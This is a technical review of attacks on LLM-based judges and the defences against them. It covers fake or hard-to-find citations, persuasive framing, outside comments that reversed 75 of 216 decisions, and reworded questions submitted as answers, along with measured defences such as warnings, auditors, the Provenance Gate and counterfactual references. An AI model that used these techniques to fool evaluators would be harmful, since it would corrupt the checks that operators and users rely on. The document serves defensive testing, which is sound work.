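A labelled sample can also mislead if it includes too few of the assertions that the checker passes. *GANDR* (2026) compared a legal support checker with two law-trained annotators on 148 assertions, chosen so that the checker had passed only a quarter of them. The checker caught 87.5% of the assertions that the annotators questioned, and 80.2% of its flags were right. These figures imply that the annotators questioned about a third of the assertions it passed. In ordinary use the checker presumably passes more, so it would miss a larger share of the bad ones.

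The checker also needs clear instructions. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, has its support checker use only the quoted passage as evidence and ignore outside knowledge. Otherwise, the checker might approve a source that doesn't support the claim because the claim is true. If the passage contradicts any part of the claim, the verdict is "contradicted", even if the passage supports other parts.

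### What an exact quotation proves

Comparing a quotation with its source is a much simpler check. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used it in an early experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models that could read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge that couldn't read the story had to choose. A program marked each quotation as verified if it exactly matched part of the story and as unverified otherwise. The researchers instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations.

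An exact-match check proves that the quoted words are in the source, but not that they are relevant or in context. For example, "bats are blind" is an exact quotation from "People who think bats are blind are mistaken." The check can also reject an accurate quotation because of a changed comma or a hyphen at a line break.

Even so, GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately when it saw quotations alongside the debaters' arguments than when it saw the arguments alone. It did best with quotations alone, probably because the side with the wrong answer had fewer chances to mislead it. This is a reason to give a judge the relevant passage without the author's commentary. Judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite their instructions, so it may be safer to remove those quotations.

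### Giving the judge the finding

A judge can be misled by an incomplete finding even when it has better evidence. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in November 2026 with 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. Such outdated documents exist and may support a claim, but they are no longer in force. Each answer named the document that specified some technology on a given date, and the judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents.

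With a correct record of replacements, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record reads "in force" | Record reads "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
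| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even when its wording was literally true. An explicit warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches in three judges, though the improvement for Claude wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

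For each outdated citation, the researchers wrote three correct answers as matched controls. One cited the new document, another cited the old document at a date before its replacement, and the third cited an old document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. With the "in force" record, GPT-5.5 and Gemini wrongly flagged none of the 48 updated documents. With the warning, they wrongly flagged 8 and 6 respectively, the same as with no record.

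In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations but also flagged 43 of 48 controls with an earlier date, whose citations were correct on that date. It seems to have flagged old documents in general.

After the runs, Shah and colleagues found an imbalance in the updated documents, which they call decoys (not the same as decoy citations). Among pairs with nearly identical titles, the median similarity between abstracts was 0.80 for replacements and 0.17 for updates, so a judge could have told them apart by noticing that a replacement repeats the old abstract. This weakens the evidence that the judges understood which documents had been replaced. The imbalance doesn't explain the effect of the incomplete record, because those comparisons used the same documents.

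A failed citation lookup is better reported as "not found in Crossref or OpenAlex on 3 March" than as "does not exist". The results are a reason to add a plain warning that these databases have gaps, and to test whether the judge responds to it. If the checker has the source's text, it should also give the judge the relevant passage and the decision on whether the source supports the claim.

### Paywalled, offline and newly published sources

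Some real sources, such as paywalled articles, are hard to check. A public record can confirm that the article exists, and the abstract may support or contradict the claim. If the abstract doesn't mention the claim, the finding should be "exists, support unchecked", because the evidence could be in the full text. A checker can often resolve this by getting the full text through a library or a subscription.

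Print-only books and old reports may be missing from every online index the checker searches. Library catalogues can confirm that many of them exist, but someone still has to find the cited page. An author can supply a scan, but a dishonest author could alter it. For an important claim, the checker should get an independent copy.

A newly published paper may not be in databases yet. The checker can look on the journal's or conference's own site, record the date of the search and try again later. An identifier that doesn't work on the day of publication is weak evidence that the paper was made up.

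Attackers can exploit a judge's inability to check some sources by inventing one that is plausibly hard to find. Trusting every unchecked source would reward the attacker, but rejecting them all would punish honest authors. A judge that checks facts should instead assess the claim as though the citation weren't there. If only the missing source could settle the claim, the judge should mark it "unverified", and a person can follow it up if it matters enough.

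## Reducing reliance on presentation and confirming the result

A confident tone or a forceful argument can still sway a judge that looks up sources, and many judges run without search. An operator can instead change the judge's instructions, simplify the content before the judge sees it, add a second check or limit which text may affect the verdict. Some of these defences have cut errors substantially in tests, but a defence can look successful because it makes the judge discount every citation, including good ones.

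### Warnings and self-criticism

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* compared a warning with two forms of criticism. The warning described authority bias and told the judge to ignore whether an answer had references. In self-debiasing, the judge gave a verdict, looked for signs of bias in it and then decided again. In the third method, the criticism came from RBD-8B, a separate model trained on four biases other than authority bias. The table shows accuracy on the authority test, where only the wrong answers cited invented studies.

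| Judge | Ordinary instruction | Warning | Self-debiasing | RBD-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

The judges' ordinary instruction already included a general reminder to avoid bias, which wasn't enough. The warning adds no model calls, while self-debiasing adds two. On the study's test of confidence cues, both methods raised the accuracy of gpt-oss and Gemma by 3 to 4 points, and Opus had almost no errors to correct.

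Opus made 106 errors on the authority test with the ordinary instruction. The warning corrected 62 of them and self-debiasing only 28. When self-debiasing failed, Opus typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still judged its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Asking directly whether the chosen answer is true might work better, since the self-debiasing instruction covered only bias.

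An operator usually won't know which cue an attacker will use. Opus gained 2 points on the authority test when the self-criticism instruction mentioned only "any systematic bias", and 5.6 points when it defined all seven biases in the study, the same gain as when it named the bias being tested. The warnings always named the bias being tested, so their gains may be smaller in real use.

These gains are hard to interpret because the test made every wrong answer look stronger and every right one look weaker. A judge could score 100% by always choosing the answer without a citation, even if it knew nothing about the subject. The warning may have improved the judges' reasoning or just made them distrust citations. To find out which, a tester would need to put citations on some of the right answers too. As described earlier, warnings also failed to stop some kinds of persuasion.

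### Rubrics and general defences

The rest of a judge's instruction also matters. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li and colleagues used RobustJudge, their testing framework, to compare three common prompt templates and one of their own on translation. To pass, the judge had to prefer a reference translation to a poor one containing an attack. The table gives the percentage of failures, averaged over three attacks.

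| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.7 | 15.4 | 9.7 | 3.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3 | 61.7 | 44.3 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4 | 1.1 | 42.8 | 1.1 |

To make the optimised template, the researchers changed one part at a time, such as the criteria or whether the judge had to write its own answer first. On OpenChat, the model they tuned it on, the template did worse than Arena-Hard even against the attack used for tuning (14.2% failures compared with 3.3%), although they say it consistently beat the existing templates. A template that protects one judge may therefore leave another exposed. These attacks imitated finished evaluations or reasoning, so the results may not apply to citations.

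RobustJudge also measured how much eight general defences interfere with honest content. The next table shows five of them, with the last row derived from the paper's figures. "Normal function kept" means the share of honest inputs that the two filters accepted or, for the other defences, how well they preserved the judge's usual scores.

| Defence | Attacks still successful | Normal function kept |
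|---|---|---|
| Splitting words into unusual fragments | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Blocking text with high perplexity | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Asking a language model to detect attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Marking where the content begins and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Adding a defensive instruction | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| None | 59.7% | 100% |

Li and colleagues average the two columns, attack success and loss of normal function, into one score, where lower is better. The model-based detector has the best score of any defence, 30.3%, but using no defence scores slightly better, at 29.9%. The formula gives both kinds of failure equal weight, so this result doesn't mean that defences are useless. An operator who expects frequent or harmful attacks may accept a greater loss of normal function than one with mostly honest users.

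### Rewriting content into plain claims

Another model or a person can reduce a submission to its claims before the judge sees it. For example, "A distinguished professor's research leaves no doubt that bats are blind" becomes "Claim: bats are blind. Source offered: unnamed research, unchecked." This removes the prestige and the certainty but still records that the author offered a source.

The rewriter can make mistakes, such as dropping a qualification, correcting an error in the original or changing "may cause" to "causes". It also reads the original text, so persuasive wording may influence it. A tester should check a sample of rewrites for changes in meaning and count any false verdicts those changes cause. Splitting words into fragments did a lot of damage in RobustJudge, but that result is a poor guide to the harm rewriting might do, because splitting doesn't try to produce readable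 text.

Rewriting suits fact-checking best. A judge that rates quality may need the original wording to assess clarity, and a safety judge may need it to recognise an insult or a quotation. Rewriting also can't remove a false premise, since the premise is itself a claim.

### Auditing by a different model

A second model can review the first model's reasoning before the verdict becomes final. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on exam questions. Qwen2.5 72B answered each question after reading a cue that favoured one option. An auditor model from another developer, given no warning about bias, then read the question, the cue, Qwen's reasoning and its answer, and gave the final answer.

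For authority, the cue was an expert endorsement, not a citation. Qwen alone answered 66.5% of these questions correctly.

| Auditor | Auditor working alone | Qwen followed by auditor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 82.8% |
| GLM-5 | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.5% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.5% | 58.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 82.0% | 50.0% |

Three of the five auditors made the result worse. Kimi resisted authority best on its own but was the worst auditor, so an operator needs to test a model as an auditor before relying on it as one. The best auditor also depends on the cue. When the user stated a preferred answer, GLM-5 raised accuracy from 65.5% to 89.0%, while GPT-4o lowered it slightly.

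The paper argues that the auditor should come from a different model family, but it offers little evidence for this. When Qwen2.5 72B audited a smaller Qwen model, accuracy on the authority questions was 74.0%, higher than with four of the five auditors from other families. The comparison isn't exact because the audited model was different.

Wang, Lou and colleagues propose choosing the auditor by type of bias. This gave 88.4% accuracy across four kinds of cue, up from 80.5% for Qwen alone, but it requires the operator to know which cue is present. Kimi alone averaged 88.6% on the same four cues, though on a larger set of questions. Auditing therefore makes most sense if the operator can't replace the original judge. It roughly doubles the response time, and two models without search may both accept the same invented source.

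### Separating trusted facts from outside comments

Some judges read a trusted record along with comments from outsiders. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) used such comments to attack Jev, which gives fixed-format verdicts instead of free text. The comments added no facts but argued for a different reading of the record, and they reversed 75 of 216 correct decisions.

Their defence, the Provenance Gate, requires the operator to label where each piece of text came from. It then works as follows.

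1. The judge gives a verdict on the record alone.
2. It gives another after reading all the later entries.
3. It gives a third after reading only the record and entries from authorised sources.
4. The gate returns the third verdict and reports a possible attack if the second one differs.

If the authorised entries changed the verdict, the gate also checks whether they changed the facts or the decision rule. It sends apparent rule changes to a person. The method adds at most one call to those the application already makes.

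The gate blocked all 75 attacks, but this follows from its design, since outside comments can't change a verdict that the judge reaches without them. It also blocks an outsider's correction of a real mistake, unless an authorised reviewer adopts the correction. The gate relies on accurate labels, so an attacker who can put unlabelled text into the trusted record gets past it.

The gate can't directly protect a judge from decoy citations, because the whole submission is untrusted and removing it would leave nothing to judge. But an operator can apply the same idea to the evidence by having the judge treat the passage a checker retrieved as trusted and the author's description of the source as untrusted. The submission's tone and arguments could still mislead the judge.

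### Judging against a false reference answer

A judge with a reference answer should change its verdict when the reference changes. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) uses this to detect "blind" attacks, which are answers written to pass whatever the correct answer is.

1. Judge the answer against the true reference. If it fails, reject it.
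2. If it passes, judge it again against a deliberately false reference, such as an unrelated word.
3. Accept the answer if it fails the second test, and flag it if it passes both.

In a blind attack, the verdict depends on the question and the submitted text but not on the reference. The paper writes this as

V(q, â, a) ⊥ a | q, â

where V is the verdict, q the question, â the submitted answer and a the reference. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Suppose the question is "Are bats blind?" and the true reference is "No, they can see." The operator picks "penguin" as the false reference.

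| Submitted answer | True reference | "Penguin" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bats can see | Pass | Fail | Accepted |
| The question, reworded | Pass | Pass | Flagged |
| Bats are blind, with a persuasive fake study | Pass | Fail | Wrongly accepted |

In the third row, the fake study leads the judge to overlook the true reference but gives it no reason to accept "penguin". The attack isn't blind, because it supports one specific false claim. Using "Yes, bats are blind" as the false reference would catch the attack, because the answer would then pass both tests. This could work for yes-or-no questions, but an open question has too many possible false answers for an operator to guess the attacker's.

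Liu and colleagues tested reworded questions submitted as answers. In this table, "bad answers" are an equal mix of these reworded questions and ordinary wrong answers. The figures for bad answers after the check are derived from the paper's precision and recall.

| Judge | Bad answers accepted, before | After | Correct answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 50.3% | 0.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
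| GPT-4o | 48.5% | 0.5% | 97.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemma 12B | 41.2% | 2.3% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 32.3% | 11.8% | 90.2% | 87.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.1% | 26.2% | 89.0% | 75.7% |

The check worked very well with the stronger judges, but the original instruction partly caused the problem. It required the judge to accept an answer that "aligns with the question" and to reject one that stated something different from the reference. A reworded question aligns with the original and states no answer, so a judge that accepted it was arguably following the instruction. A better instruction might have prevented many of these errors without a second test.

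The check adds one call for each answer that passes the first test, and it works only where a reference answer exists. A false reference can also match the correct answer by accident, so Liu and colleagues suggest using several false references.

### Low confidence as a trigger for human review

Sending uncertain verdicts to a person is sensible, but it misses mistakes made with high confidence. Wang, Chi and Jiang tested this rule on Jev. The rule sent yes-or-no answers to review if their probability was between 40% and 60%, and other answers if their confidence was below 80%.

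The rule sent 48 of the 75 successful attacks (64%) to review, but also 56 of the 216 correct decisions on unattacked content (26%). At these rates, if attacks succeeded on 50 of 1,000 items and the other 950 verdicts were correct, a person would review 32 attacks and about 247 correct verdicts, and 18 attacks would be missed.

The rule also caught a much smaller share of attacks on yes-or-no questions than the overall 64% suggests. An attack on one of these questions counted as successful only if it pushed the probability at least 10 points past 50%, and the review range ends at that same point. The rule could therefore catch almost none of the 20 successful attacks on those questions, and nearly all of its 48 catches must have come from the other 55. When the attack was rerun with the rule in place, it succeeded on 13 of 60 items, down from 21.

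Jev's confidence comes from its output probabilities. Confidence that a judge states in words may be even less informative. In Dutta and Moharir's tests, judges reported high confidence even in verdicts they dropped when challenged.

An operator can send an item to review if removing its references changes the verdict, if two judges disagree, or if the claim depends on a source that a checker couldn't find. None of these signals proves that the verdict is wrong. For example, removing good evidence should sometimes change it. People should also review a random sample of confident acceptances, because only that sample shows how many errors the other checks miss.

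### When a defence overcorrects

A judge that ignores every citation passes a test that uses only fake citations, but it also ignores the evidence in real ones. The invented figures below compare four judges on wrong answers they had originally rejected and on true claims too obscure to recognise from memory.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted after adding a decoy | True claims accepted without a source | True claims accepted with a supporting passage |
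|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 55% | 85% |
| Ignores every citation | 0% | 55% | 55% |
| Distrusts every citation | 0% | 55% | 20% |
| Checks whether the passage supports the claim | 4% | 55% | 83% |

A naive test that measures only the first column ranks the second and third judges highest. In the last column, ignoring citations lowers the judge's score on well-supported claims by 30 points, and distrusting them lowers it by 65. The fourth judge accepts a few decoys but is far more useful than either.

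The test of well-cited work needs claims that the judge can't easily verify without the source. If the judge already accepts nearly all of them without a source, the test won't show the harm of ignoring evidence. Each true claim should also appear with an irrelevant source, as in any matched test.

### An acceptance procedure

The operator should decide what counts as success before anyone sees the results. The following procedure tests the whole system, including any source lookup and human review.

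1. **Set the limits.** For example, the operator might require false acceptance below 5%, a rise of no more than 2 points in false rejection of well-cited work, and human review of no more than 10% of items. The upper end of the confidence interval should meet each limit, not just the measured rate. With no false acceptances in 59 independent items, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. With one false acceptance, the test needs 93 items.

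2. **Build a balanced test set.** It should include wrong answers with and without decoys, and right answers with decoys, genuine support or no source. Some right answers should contain honest hedging. Neutral text controls for length.

3. **Hold out some cue types.** The people building the defence might work with invented journal articles and strengtheners, while the final test adds misdescribed sources and forged checks. Holding out new examples of a familiar cue isn't enough. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, RBD-8B lowered accuracy in five of nine combinations of judges and biases outside its training, although it helped against authority.

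4. **Test the finished system.** Developers should fix the models, instructions and review rules before the final run. Testers then run the old and new systems on the same items and record every verdict, including the ones that go to a person.

5. **Let testers adapt to the defence.** They should know how it works, see its verdicts and have a fixed number of attempts. Wang, Chi and Jiang found that telling Jev to treat outside comments as unverified opinions blocked 55% of known attacks. When the attack ran again against that instruction, its successes fell by only 30%. RobustJudge didn't test attackers who knew the defence, so its figures may be too optimistic.

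6. **Compare the errors and costs together.** One way is to calculate the expected cost per item:

   K = πAL + (1 − π)RM + vh + m

Here π is the share of bad content, A the false acceptance rate and R the false rejection rate, both after human review. L and M are the costs of a false acceptance and a false rejection, v is the share of items reviewed, h the cost of a review and m the extra computing cost.

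7. **Accept the defence only if it meets every limit.** If it fails and the developers change it, the next test needs new items and new held-out cues. The operator should repeat the test after changing the model, its instructions or the source checker.

An invented example shows why the share of bad content matters in step 6. A false acceptance costs 50 units, a false rejection 5 and a review 2. The defence cuts the false acceptance rate from 25% to 5% but raises the false rejection rate from 10% to 14%. It also sends 10% of items to review and adds 0.01 units of computing cost per item.

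| Share of bad content | Cost per item without the defence | Cost per item with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.62 | 0.93 |

The defence saves money when 5% of the content is bad but loses money when only 1% is. In both cases it fails the example limit in step 1, because it raises false rejection by 4 points.
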